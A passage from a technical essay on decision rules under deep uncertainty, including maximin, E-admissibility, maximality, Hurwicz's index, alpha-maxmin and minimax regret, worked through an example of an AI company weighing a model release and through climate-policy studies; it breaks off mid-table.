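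This method makes its likelihood judgments visible. Someone must choose the baseline, decide which past cases are comparable and set an acceptable error rate. The baseline must also include every state that matters, because the formula multiplies the baseline probabilities, so a state that starts at zero stays at zero. If the company never considered that a careless rival might take over the field, no value of θ would make its decision account for that danger.

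### Possible or merely likely enough?

Defenders of worst-case rules can reply that a bound marks only what is possible. A scientist who says that the sea could rise by 2 metres has not said how likely this is, or whether it is more likely than a rise of 1.5 metres. Decision theorists often leave the judgment of what is possible to others. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, for instance, takes the set of possible models as given.

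The reply works when people move a bound because physics rules something out. Melting glaciers, for example, can't add more water than they contain. But Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped the old high-emissions path because technology and policy had made it too unlikely, not because they had shown it was impossible. Similarly, in 2001 the IPCC left out a major loss of West Antarctic ice because it considered one very unlikely this century.

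So the reply is partly right, because a bound does not rank the states inside it. But most of these exclusions are judgments that something is too unlikely to count, and the cut-off is usually unstated. One scientist may interpret "non-negligible" as one in a hundred and another as one in ten thousand. A maximin planner could therefore build different sea walls depending on whom she asked.

In a 2026 paper on decision-making with AI, Dominitz and Manski advised choosing a "realistic" set of states, neither too small nor too large. They now call this guidance too loose because it leaves open what "realistic" means.

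### Harms that nobody can fully list

For AI, the list itself may be incomplete. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. They argue that analysts must be able to describe AI's harms before assigning them probabilities, and that people tend to look only for disasters like past ones.

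They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Their model is an American terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Repeating the exercise would identify more dangers that no one had yet imagined.

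Under maximin, a danger could have no influence until someone wrote it down, and then determine the whole decision. Carpenter and colleagues avoid this by giving each scenario a probability, which they expect to curb both complacency and overreaction. But this requires the estimates that maximin was meant to avoid, and the underwriters still can't price a disaster that nobody has described.

Dominitz and Manski (November 2026) try to avoid a sharp division between included and excluded states without using probabilities. They give each state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1. These numbers need not add up to 1, so a planner can raise one without lowering another. She can multiply the regret in each state by its membership and choose the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. They advise against weighting utilities this way under maximin. If every utility is positive, a state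 with zero membership has a weighted utility of zero, which is the lowest possible value, so an impossible state would become the worst case.

Suppose the AI company gives the safe state a membership of 1 and catastrophe a membership of 0.005. The largest weighted regret is 990 × 0.005, or 4.95, for releasing and 10 for holding, so the company releases. It would hold if the membership of catastrophe were above 10/990, or about 0.0101. That equals odds of 1 to 99, which is the 1% threshold under expected utility, so in this two-state decision the ratio of the memberships determines the choice exactly as the odds would.

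With more states, minimizing the largest weighted regret and maximizing expected utility can lead to different choices. If the company lists three separate catastrophes, each with a membership of 0.005 and a utility of −990, the largest weighted regret from releasing is still 4.95, so it still releases. Dividing the memberships by their total would turn them into probabilities, with a combined chance of catastrophe of about 1.5%, and expected utility would favour holding. Dominitz and Manski show that ranking choices by the sum of their membership-weighted utilities, instead of by their largest weighted regret, is equivalent to using expected utility whenever the memberships have a finite total. They insist that membership is different from likelihood, but acknowledge that a committed Bayesian might interpret it as the probability that a state is possible.

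Dominitz and Manski also add a *residual state* to cover possibilities nobody has named. They mention economists who modelled the Federal Reserve's thinking from 1960 onward and gave a 1% prior to each of two theories that nobody had yet developed. Dominitz and Manski would put such theories in the residual state and ask only for limits on how much better or worse one option could be than another in that state.

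If the company thinks that, in some unnamed state, releasing could be up to 5,000 worse than holding and never better, it should hold when the residual state's membership is above 10/5,000, or 0.002. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to choose a degree of membership, and they plan to ask real decision-makers for theirs.

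## Releasing an AI model when experts disagree: rules for a set of probabilities

Suppose the AI company has decided which states and priors to take seriously. Its experts' estimates of the probability that a full release would cause a catastrophe range from 0.1% to 5%, and the company uses this whole range as its set of priors. It can now also choose a staged release to a small group of customers.

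| | The model is safe | The model causes a catastrophe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −990 | 10 − 1000*p* |
| Staged release | +4 | −496 | 4 − 500*p* |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of a full release would be worth +5 if the model is safe and −495 if it is not. The staged release is worth 1 less than that in either case, perhaps because of administrative costs. Companies also stage releases to learn from them, but the table leaves out that benefit for now.

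The experts' rankings of the options depend on their estimates:

| Expert's probability of catastrophe | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8% | Release | Staged release | Hold |
| 0.8% to 1% | Release | Hold | Staged release |
| 1% to 1.2% | Hold | Release | Staged release |
| Above 1.2% | Hold | Staged release | Release |

No expert ranks the staged release first, and a company that follows maxmin expected utility doesn't choose it either. Every risky option has its lowest expected utility at 5%, where releasing is worth −40 and the staged release −21, so the company holds. But some theorists think a disagreement this wide can leave more than one acceptable option, and that a rule should exclude only the unacceptable ones.

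### E-admissibility and maximality

Isaac Levi proposed such a rule in 1974. Under *E-admissibility*, a person may choose any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one prior in her set. The company may therefore release, which is best under the priors from 0.1% to 1%, or hold, which is best under those from 1% to 5%. It may not stage the release, because that is not best under any prior in the set.

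The statistician Peter Walley endorsed a looser rule, *maximality*, which permits any option unless one alternative has a higher expected utility under every prior in the set. This is Bewley's unanimity condition without his preference for the status quo. Under maximality, the company may stage the release. Staging is better than holding when the probability is below 0.8% and better than releasing when it is above 1.2%, so neither alternative is better under every prior.

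In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) explain the difference by imagining a politician with a committee of advisers. Under E-admissibility, she needs one adviser who thinks her choice is the best of all the options. Under maximality, she can rely on different advisers for different comparisons, however much they disagree. The company could therefore defend a staged release under maximality by citing an optimist who prefers it to holding the model and a pessimist who prefers it to releasing the model, even if both would prefer another option to a staged release.

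Jansen and colleagues propose a rule in between, which limits how far apart those advisers' estimates can be. For the staged release, the closest pair of experts who could defend it give 0.8% and 1.2%, so a company could stage the release only if its limit were at least 0.4 percentage points.

Better evidence can shorten the list of acceptable options under both rules. The company would have to release the model if the experts narrowed their range to 0.1–0.9%, and hold it back if they narrowed it to 2–5%. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, counts this as an advantage over maxmin expected utility, which usually picks a single option even when the chooser knows nothing about the probabilities.

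When more than one option remains, a company might ask how much of its range supports each. Jansen and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the set of priors under which an option is best. Holding is best over 4 percentage points of the company's range and releasing over only 0.9, so holding seems to have more support. But if the company measures by ratios instead, releasing has more support, because it is best over a tenfold range (0.1% to 1%) and holding over a fivefold one (1% to 5%). The company would have to decide which scale reflects its evidence, which is close to deciding how likely the different estimates are to be right.

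### Which rules guarantee a prior

Some rules allow only choices that are best under at least one prior in the set. Others guarantee this only if the company can also randomise.

| Rule | Choice in the example | Guarantees a prior without randomising | Guarantees a prior with randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Release or hold | Yes | Yes |
| Maximality | Any of the three | No | Yes |
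| Maxmin expected utility | Hold | No | Yes |
| Highest best-case expected utility | Release | Yes | Yes |

The last column assumes that the set of priors has no gaps and includes its own endpoints, as the company's does.

E-admissibility guarantees by definition that some prior in the set supports the chosen option. More surprisingly, Troffaes proves that the same holds for the optimistic rule in the last row. That rule selects the option whose highest expected utility over the set is greatest, here releasing, which has an expected utility of 9 at 0.1%. At the prior where the chosen option reaches its highest expected utility, no other option can do better, because no other option's highest expected utility is greater.

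This argument doesn't work for the pessimistic rule, maxmin expected utility. In the company's case, a prior supports the choice, since holding is best from 1% upward. But in an example from Troffaes, a person can bet on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%, and four of the bets are enough to show the problem.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value | Best if the chance of heads is |
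|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | above 67% |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | below 40% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 40% to 67% |
| D | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | never |

Under maxmin expected utility, she takes D, and she would be right that it protects her from the worst expected values of the other three bets. But whatever the chance of heads, at least one of those bets has a higher expected value than D, so her choice, like the small trial, has an empty implied interval.

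Randomising removes both exceptions. If the company tosses a fair coin to decide between releasing and holding, its expected utility is +5 if the model is safe and −495 if it is not. Both figures are 1 higher than for the staged release, so under maximality the company may no longer stage the release. In the betting example, a lottery with a 20% chance of B and an 80% chance of C is worth 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Under maxmin expected utility, the bettor would take this lottery instead of D, and it is also the best choice for someone who puts the chance of heads at exactly 40%.

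Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove the general result in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. If an option is not best under any prior in the set, some mixture of options that are each best under at least one of those priors has higher expected utility than that option under every prior in the set. So when people can choose mixtures, maximality and E-admissibility allow exactly the same choices, as Walley had already shown. Maxmin expected utility always selects a maximal option, so when mixtures are available, its choice is also best under some prior in the set.

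The company also gains many new options because releasing and holding tie at 1%. Both rules allow it to release with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, for example. Each of these lotteries implies a probability of exactly 1%, which is far more precise than any of the experts' evidence could justify.

The guarantee for maxmin expected utility fails if the chooser sees no benefit in randomising. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) describes a form of maxmin expected utility in which the chooser is indifferent to randomising before the state is settled. If she values the lottery between B and C at the weighted average of their separate worst cases, it is worth 0.2 × 1.20 + 0.8 × 2.28, or about 2.06, so she still chooses D. No prior fits that choice, even though the lottery is available.

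### The dispute between Levi, Walley and Seidenfeld

Levi objects that maximality leaves out information. Suppose the company could learn enough from a staged release to add 2 to its value in both states. The staged release would then have an expected utility of 6 − 500*p* and be the best option when *p* is between 0.8% and 1.2%. Under E-admissibility, the company could now choose a staged release, which it previously had to reject. Under maximality, nothing changes, because the company could already choose any of the three options.

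In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) makes this argument with two opposite bets and the option of not betting. Each bet wins $55 in one state and loses $45 in the other, and the chooser has no idea which state is more likely. Not betting is never best, because both bets have an expected value of $5 if the states are equally likely, and otherwise one of them is worth more. If the bets instead win $45 and lose $55, not betting is best whenever the probability of each state is between 45% and 55%. Maximality allows all three options in both cases. Levi thinks a rational person should care about the difference between the cases, and should only choose an option that is best under at least one prior she takes seriously.

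Walley answered that the two rules agree if the menu includes all mixtures, which he thought a reasonable assumption. Levi replied that such menus are the exception, and that if mixtures were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options. Levi's description is more realistic for the AI company, because a board could hardly commit to a coin toss.

But if the company can't toss a coin, Levi also loses the best argument against the staged release, that a coin toss would be better in both states. The remaining argument, that every expert would choose something else, seems less decisive. Experts who put the probability below 0.8% or above 1.2% rank the staged release second, and a board that could not tell which expert was right might reasonably want to avoid an option that some of them ranked last. Levi would answer that the utilities have to justify such a compromise,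 for example by including the value of what the company learns from it.

Under E-admissibility, the company may stage the release if the only alternative is to hold, because a prior below 0.8% supports it, or if the only alternative is a full release, because a prior above 1.2% supports it. Oddly, it may not stage the release when all three options are available. Theorists who treat choice as a ranking regard this as inconsistent, and maximality avoids it. Levi accepts it because different priors support the staged release in the two pairwise choices, and he does not think the options need a single fixed ranking.

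If a regulator banned full releases, E-admissibility could allow a company to choose a staged release that the rule had previously excluded. This makes sense for an optimistic expert, who would most like a full release but prefers a staged one to none.

Levi allows a second test for choosing among the E-admissible options, such as picking the one with the highest worst-case expected utility. The company would then hold, as it does under maxmin expected utility. But Levi denies that this test makes the company's probabilities more pessimistic. The experts' estimates have already ruled out the options they can, and the second test reflects what the company values. This makes clear where caution enters the decision, though it can make choices even less consistent. In Levi's example, a cautious person would refuse either $55 bet if it were the only one on offer, but would have to take one if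 both were available.

Levi had accepted maximality in certain special cases until the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld persuaded him to give it up altogether. Seidenfeld had also argued against maxmin expected utility for decisions made in sequence. In their joint paper with Schervish and Kadane, he and Levi add that both rules depend on comparing options in pairs, which loses information about the set of priors.

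Their example has three states and a set of priors that is missing part of its boundary, just as the set of probabilities "below 5%" leaves out 5% itself. One option is not best under any prior in the set, but no mixture of the other options is better than it under every prior. Maximality therefore allows that option even when randomising is possible, while E-admissibility rules it out. This difference matters for the theory but would rarely matter to a company, because few experts could explain why their range included 4.999% but not 5%.

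Two familiar tests of a decision rule do not settle the dispute. The first is whether a bookmaker could offer someone a series of bets that she accepts and that together lose money whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues show that this cannot happen under any of the three rules if she takes only bets that the rule clearly favours over not betting. If the bets together lost money in every state, their total expected value would be negative under any prior, so at least one bet would have a negative expected value under that prior and the rule would not clearly favour it. The second test is whether a set of reasonable conditions leads to one rule. De Bock's *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) gives such conditions for both E-admissibility and maximality, so choosing between the rules requires choosing between the conditions.

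### Hurwicz's index

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should consider both the worst result and the best. She chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

α × (worst result) + (1 − α) × (best result)

If α is 1, this is maximin, and if α is 0, she considers only the best result. Some writers use α to weight the best case instead, which reverses the scale.

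Releasing the model gives the AI company a score of −990α + 10(1 − α), or 10 − 1000α. This is the formula for expected utility with α in place of *p*. The company therefore judges a release as if catastrophe had probability α, and holds if α is above 1%. Even a company that gave 98% of the weight to the best case would hold. The staged release scores 4 − 500α, so it never has the highest score.

According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz was more interested in the general idea that only the best and worst results should count. He derived it from four conditions. Preferences must be transitive, and an option that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. The other two conditions express ignorance. Relabelling the states should not matter, and neither should splitting a state in two when each option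 has the same result in both parts.

Together, these conditions are very strong, though they look harmless. Suppose there are three states. Model A causes a catastrophe in one of them, and model B in two. Each model is worth 10 in the states where it doesn't cause a catastrophe.

1. Compare B with its mirror image, which is worth 10 where B causes a catastrophe and causes one where B is worth 10.
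2. Neither B nor its mirror image distinguishes between the two states in which B fails, so we can merge those states. Each model now has one good state and one bad state.
3. The two models differ only in the labels of their states, so they are equally good.
4. The mirror image fails in only one of the original three states. It is therefore model A with different labels, and A is no better than B.

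So an engineer who fixes one of B's two faults would not improve it by this standard, although the repaired model does better in one state and worse in none. The 2020 post points out that the conditions contradict each other if we also require that such a change make an option better. In effect, someone who is completely ignorant in Hurwicz's sense can't say that two ways of failing are worse than one, because that would treat the number of states as evidence about probability.

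### The same α, two probabilities

The company's experts give it more information than that. In *α-maxmin expected utility*, the chooser scores each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility over her set of priors, using the same weights for every option. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses this rule for a planner because it requires only the set of priors, not a baseline prior or penalty like Hansen and Sargent's.

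Releasing looks worst at 5% and best at 0.1%. The company therefore judges it as if the probability of catastrophe were

α × 5% + (1 − α) × 0.1% = 0.1% + 4.9α percentage points

This reaches the 1% threshold when α is 0.9/4.9, or about 0.18. The company releases the model if α is below that value and holds it if α is above. The turning point depends heavily on the highest estimate. If that estimate were 10% instead of 5%, with the others unchanged, the company would hold at any α above about 0.09.

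The formula gives a different probability for something that pays off in a catastrophe. The earlier contract costs 0.5 and pays 100 if the model proves dangerous. Its expected value is lowest when the probability of danger is 0.1% and highest when it is 5%, so the company judges it as if the probability were (5 − 4.9α)%. The company buys the contract if that figure is above 0.5%, which means α must be below about 0.92.

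| α | As-if probability for releasing | As-if probability for the contract | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% | Release, buy |
| 0.1 | 0.59% | 4.51% | Release, buy |
| 0.3 | 1.57% | 3.53% | Hold, buy |
| 0.5 | 2.55% | 2.55% | Hold, buy |
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | Hold, refuse |

The two figures agree only when α is one half, but the choices often fit a single prior even when the figures differ. Releasing and buying both make sense at any probability from 0.5% to 1%, and holding and buying both make sense at any probability of 1% or more. Only a very pessimistic company, with α above 0.92, makes a pair of choices that no single prior fits. An observer who saw only these two decisions could easily mistake the less pessimistic companies for ordinary maximisers of expected utility.

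### Attitude or belief?

Economists usually treat α as an attitude to ambiguity. In *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (2025), for example, the set of priors represents the ambiguity an investor perceives, and α measures how much she dislikes it. The review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) also reports Strat's interpretation of α as the chooser's subjective probability that the ambiguity will turn out unfavourably.

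Strat's interpretation works well for a company that only decides about releases. If α is 0.3, the company might think there is a 30% chance that the true figure is 5% and a 70% chance that it is 0.1%. That averages to 1.57%, the probability in the table. But when the same company considers the contract, a low probability of catastrophe is unfavourable, so it would have to believe there is a 70% chance that the true figure is 5%, even though nothing about the model has changed. Unless α is one half, the company's beliefs would have to depend on what it stood to gain.

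So α is better understood as an attitude, but it is hard to measure separately from the set. With a range from 0.1% to 5% and an α of 0.75, the company's figures are about 3.8% for releasing and 1.3% for the contract. A company that saw less ambiguity but was as pessimistic as possible, with a range from 1.3% to 3.8% and an α of 1, would have the same figures and make the same choice from any menu with these two states. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) acknowledges that its experiment can't separate α from the set. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) shows that α does have a unique value if we also know which options the person is sure how to rank, provided she leaves some unranked.

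Choices based on α can be unreasonable even if α is treated as an attitude. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) imagines Blaise choosing between a secular life and one of many rival faiths, with no evidence that favours one god over another. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. A faith is worth +9 if its own god exists, −11 if another does and −1 if none does. Under Hurwicz's rule, Blaise prefers any faith to a secular life unless α is very high.

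Since the faiths seem equally good, Blaise considers picking one at random. But with 30 faiths, a random pick is worth about −10.3 if one of the gods exists and −1 if none does, so a secular life is better in every state. Picking a particular faith on a whim seems no wiser, because it is better than a secular life only if its god has at least a 5% chance of existing, and 30 rival gods cannot each have a 5% chance. Blaise concludes that he would be acting on an inflated hope for whichever god he happened to pick, and chooses a secular life. Yet each faith is E-admissible, because for each god, a completely ignorant person's set of priors includes some that favour that god.

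## Climate policy chosen by minimax regret

Minimax regret scores an option by how far it falls short of the best one in each state, whereas Hurwicz's rule scores each option on its own results. Minimax regret has attracted climate economists because they have many models and no agreed way to weight them.

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built models of the world's economy and climate from four interchangeable parts.

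| Part | Versions | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic scenario | 5 | Population, economic growth, and emissions without new policies |
| Climate model | 2 | Warming caused by those emissions |
| Cost of cutting emissions | 2 | The cost, and whether net removal of carbon can begin in 2050 or only in 2100 |
| Damage function | 5 | Economic losses caused by warming |

This gives 100 combinations, and they treated each one as a possible state of the world. They then chose a policy in four steps.

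1. For each model, they found the path of emissions cuts up to 2300 that gives the highest expected welfare. This produced 100 candidate policies.
2. They tested every candidate in every model, which gave 10,000 results.
3. They calculated each candidate's regret in each model, meaning how far it fell short of the policy designed for that model.
4. They picked the candidate whose largest regret was smallest.

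The winning policy ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidates take longer, and 30% don't get there until after 2100. Under the winning policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Under some other candidates, it reaches 5°C in the worst model. When Rennels and colleagues instead gave every model the same probability and maximised average welfare, the resulting policy reached zero emissions nearly thirty years later.

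Their method does use probabilities within each model. The parameters have probability distributions, represented for one of the climate models by 10,000 sampled settings, and they score a policy by its average welfare over those distributions. So they apply expected utility within each model and minimax regret only between models.

### The models behind the largest regrets

In this study, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes less than that amount. In the worst cases, it causes fifteen times as much.

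Most of this is due to one of the five damage functions, which Burke and two co-authors published in 2015. In that function, warming slows economic growth, so the losses build up over time. In the other four, warming reduces output only in the year it occurs. The highest regrets come from slow policies in models that use the 2015 function.

The choice of policy also depends on the five socioeconomic scenarios, which range from "Sustainability" to "Fossil-fueled Development" (Cai 2025, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*). A planner who assumes the first expects low emissions anyway and makes few cuts, which leads to very large losses if the world follows a dirtier path. The policy chosen by minimax regret therefore mainly insures against high emissions combined with damage to growth.

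Before using the Burke function, Rennels and colleagues capped each country's gains from warming at 500% of its normal output. Without the cap, the function gives cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland gains of up to thousands of times their normal output over several centuries. These gains would outweigh the losses of hot countries, which cannot lose more than everything they produce. The cap is a sensible judgment about which results are believable, and it affects the function that produces the largest regrets.

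They rightly object that equal weights ignore any evidence that some models are likelier than others. But minimax regret also ignores such evidence, unless the evidence justifies removing a model from the list. Minimax regret does have one clear advantage over equal weights, which is that adding a near-copy of a model already on the list has almost no effect on the result. Two of the five damage functions come from the same meta-analysis, so equal weighting gives that meta-analysis 40% of the total weight.

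### Why mean regret and average welfare disagree

Rennels and colleagues also looked for the candidate policy with the lowest average regret across the 100 models. It also reaches zero emissions in 2050, and differs from the minimax-regret policy mainly in that its net emissions turn negative several decades later. They take this as a sign that their findings do not depend much on how they measure regret.

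At first sight, their results are inconsistent. If every model has the same weight, then

average regret = average of the best possible welfare in each model − the policy's average welfare

The first term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest average regret must have the highest average welfare. Yet the equal-weight policy reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the policy with the lowest average regret.

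The explanation is in their methods. They found the equal-weight policy by a separate search over all permitted paths, and it is not among the 100 candidates. They looked for the lowest average regret only among those candidates, each of which is the best policy for one model.

For example, suppose there are two climate models. The best policy cuts emissions by 20% in the mild model and by 100% in the severe one. A policy's regret in each model is the square of the gap, in percentage points, between its cut and that model's best cut, divided by 100 in the mild model and by 25 in the severe one.

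| Cut in emissions | Regret, mild model | Regret, severe model | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 256 | 128 | 256 |
| 73% | 28.4 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| 84% | 41.0 | 10.2 | 25.6 | 41.0 |
| 100% | 64 | 0 | 32 | 64 |

If the planner considers only the 20% and 100% cuts, each designed for a single model, average regret and maximum regret are both lower at 100%. If she can choose any cut, average regret is lowest at 84% and maximum regret is lowest at about 73%. Minimax regret therefore leads to a smaller cut than minimising average regret when both rules are applied to the full range. It would wrongly appear to lead to a larger one if the 100% cut, chosen from only two options, were compared with the 84% cut, chosen from the full range.

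This shows that Rennels and colleagues changed both the decision rule and the set of candidate paths, not that minimax regret would be more lenient with 100 models. With that many models, it can give an extreme one much more weight than equal weighting does. On their list of 100 candidate paths, a planner who weighted every model equally would also reach zero emissions in 2050. To find out how much of the thirty-year difference comes from the rule, they would need to search all permitted paths for the one whose largest regret is smallest.

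The way they built the list also guarantees that some prior would lead to their choice. Each candidate is the best policy for one model, so a planner certain of that model would choose it. However, nobody involved is certain of any of the models.

### Choosing a discount rate

*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applies minimax regret to a disagreement about values as well as facts. Economists use a discount rate to compare future costs with present ones. At 1% a year, a loss of $100 a century from now counts as about $37 today. At 7%, it counts as about 9 cents. A low rate therefore favours fast cuts in emissions. The disagreement over the rate is partly about future economic growth and partly about how much weight future people deserve.

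DeCanio and his co-authors combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, which gave 42 states. They compared the best policy for each state, plus a policy of doing nothing. They repeated this for nine combinations of abatement costs and climate damages, and each time the minimax-regret policy was one designed for a 2% rate. The chosen policy kept peak warming below 2°C in seven of the nine combinations.

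For the middle values of costs and damages, minimax regret selected the policy designed for a 2% rate and the French climate model IPSL. The table compares it with policies designed for the same climate model but other rates. Regret here is a discounted loss of world output, in the model's own units.

| Discount rate behind the policy | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.505 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 3% | 0.919 |
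| 7% | 5.128 |
| No cuts at all | 44.201 |

The 2% policy does well because it balances the regret from cutting emissions too little against the regret from cutting them too much. If the most sensitive climate model is right and the proper rate is 1%, the policy cuts too little and its regret is 0.273. If the least sensitive model is right and the proper rate is higher, it cuts too much and its regret is about 0.27.

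People who favour a low discount rate have far more influence on this balance. In one climate model, doing nothing causes a regret of 38.5 at a 1% rate but only about 0.28 at 5%, because a low rate makes losses in later centuries count for more. DeCanio and colleagues hope the rule can build consensus, since it limits how badly any group thinks the government has done. But someone who prefers 5% could object that the method makes their regret smaller by discounting it.

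The 2% result also depends on the lowest rate they considered, which was 1%. They used it to approximate the view of people who would not discount at all, because their optimisation has no solution at zero. If we delete the 1% states from their table of regrets, minimax regret selects a policy designed for a 3% rate, whose largest regret is 0.133.

A planner who was certain of the French model and a 2% discount rate would also choose the winning policy. But if people disagree about what they owe to future generations, it is unclear what it would mean to be certain that 2% is correct, and a weight on a discount rate is more like a share of influence than a probability.

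Other cautious rules can also favour stricter climate policy. In *Decision-making under model misspecification*, Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026) used rules related to maxmin expected utility and to Hansen and Sargent's penalty. They found that a planner who worries that all the models may be wrong sets a tighter limit on total emissions.

### Manski's defence

Manski has argued for minimax regret for more than twenty years, mostly in medicine and public policy. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) criticise statisticians who deal with missing survey answers by putting a prior on how non-respondents differ from respondents. They think this gives a false impression of certainty. They also say decision theory does not rank any of expected utility, maximin and minimax regret as more intelligent than the others.

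Manski recommends minimax regret partly because it is less extreme than maximin, which ignores what a cautious policy gives up. He does not claim that it finds the best policy. If no option is better than another in every state, he thinks a planner can only call her choice "reasonable".

His medical work shows why he cares about this. Doctors usually compare a new treatment with an old one using a statistical test that allows a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. These percentages don't depend on how much harm each mistake would do. For a rule that uses trial data, regret is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the welfare lost, so both mistakes are measured in the same way.

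Manski answers critics who infer a prior from a choice by treating theorems like Savage's as ways to interpret choices, not as guidance on how to choose. On this view, a planner can accept that some prior fits her decision without seeing any reason to defend that prior.

This is right about belief, but a critic can still ask why a regret of 10 in a far-fetched state should count as much as a regret of 10 in a likely one. Manski and Dominitz later proposed giving each state a degree of membership, which partly answers the objection but requires the planner to grade the states.

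### One half or one per cent

Suppose there are two options and two states. Option A is better than option B by *g* in the first state, and B is better than A by *h* in the second. The largest regret is *h* for A and *g* for B, so a planner who follows minimax regret chooses A if *g* is larger than *h*. Someone who thought the two states equally likely would do the same, because A's average advantage is then (*g* − *h*)/2.

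In the release example, the company would therefore release the model only if a safe release were worth more than 990. The only probability of catastrophe that fits its choices at all stakes is 50%, compared with 100% for the company that followed maximin. So with two options and two states, minimax regret gives the same answers as the principle of indifference.

With two options, A and B, and many states, minimax regret still chooses as if two states each had a probability of one half: the state where A has its biggest lead over B, and the state where B has its biggest lead over A. A government that used the rule to compare two policies across 100 climate models would choose as if one of two models had to be right and each was equally likely.

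The implied odds change completely if the company can release the model to a fraction *f* of its customers and the gains and losses are proportional to *f*. Its regret is then 10(1 − *f*) if the model is safe, because it has given up part of the gain, and 990*f* if the model is dangerous. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

10(1 − *f*) = 990*f*, so *f* = 10/1000, or 1%

The company releases the model to 1% of its customers, which matches the 1% probability of release when it could randomise. Manski gives a general formula of this kind for dividing patients between two treatments. He compares dividing patients in this way to not putting all one's eggs in one basket.

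A company that maximised expected utility would divide its customers only if releasing and holding were equally good, which happens at a 1% probability of catastrophe. This is also the least favourable prior. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected regret is 990*p* for a full release and 10(1 − *p*) for holding, and the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at *p* = 1%. So the same rule with the same payoffs implies a probability of 50% if the company must release to all its customers or none, and 1% if it can divide them.

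The 1% is the same threshold as in the original example, so it depends on the stakes in the same way. The company would release the model to 10% of its customers if a safe release were worth 110, and to only 0.1% if a catastrophe were worth −9,990.

The prior is only the probability of catastrophe at which the two options tie. It would be absurd as a belief, because the company would then think catastrophe ten times less likely after learning that it would be about ten times worse, and more likely after finding a new use for a safe model.

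Dividing the release makes more sense for medicines than for AI. Giving a drug to 1% of patients limits the harm to those patients, but a dangerous model might cause a full catastrophe even with few users. If any release risks the full loss of 990, a small release has the same maximum regret as a full one, and the company should hold the model back.

### Adding an option

Regret depends on the best option available, so a new option can change the choice between two old ones. Suppose a government doesn't know whether climate damage will be mild or severe. At first it can only wait or make moderate cuts. Then someone proposes rapid cuts.

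| | Mild damage | Severe damage | Largest regret before the proposal | Largest regret after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 20 | 0 | 9 | 16 |
| B: moderate cuts | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| C: rapid cuts | 0 | 16 | (not available) | 20 |

Before the proposal, the government waits (option A), because A's largest regret is 9 and B's is 10. If *p* is the probability of mild damage, A has an expected utility of 20*p* and B has one of 9 + *p*, so waiting maximizes expected utility only if *p* is at least 9/19, or about 47%.

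Rapid cuts would be worth 16 if the damage were severe. Waiting would then fall short by 16, so the government switches from waiting to moderate cuts. If *p* is the probability that the damage is not severe, rapid cuts have an expected utility of 16 − 16*p*. Moderate cuts do at least as well as rapid cuts if *p* is at least 7/17 (about 41%), and at least as well as waiting if *p* is at most 9/19 (about 47%). Choosing moderate cuts therefore implies that *p* is between 7/17 and 9/19. The earlier choice of waiting implies that *p* is at least 9/19, so the only probability that fits both decisions is 9/19, where waiting and moderate cuts have the same expected utility.

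The government has learned nothing about the climate and does not want the new option. Under expected utility, adding C could make C the best choice but could never make B better than A. Campaigners who want moderate cuts could exploit minimax regret by putting rapid cuts on the agenda.

A defender could reply that the government did learn from the proposal how much it would give up by waiting. That would be a good reason to prefer C to A. It is less clearly a reason to prefer B to A, unless the government also cares about being blamed for missing an opportunity, in which case the utilities should include that blame.

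The climate studies largely avoid this problem. They measure regret against the best permitted policy for each model, which is already among the candidates, so adding another permitted path cannot change the regrets of the existing ones. Those regrets can still change if the limits on what is permitted change. Rennels and colleagues, for instance, assume that the world can't reduce its annual emissions by more than 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from one year to the next. A higher limit would improve the best policy in some models, and so could change which of the existing candidates has the lowest maximum regret.

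Minimax regret can also choose a compromise that no prior supports, as it did with the company's small trial. Suppose the payoffs are different.

| | Mild damage | Severe damage | Largest regret | Best if *p* is |
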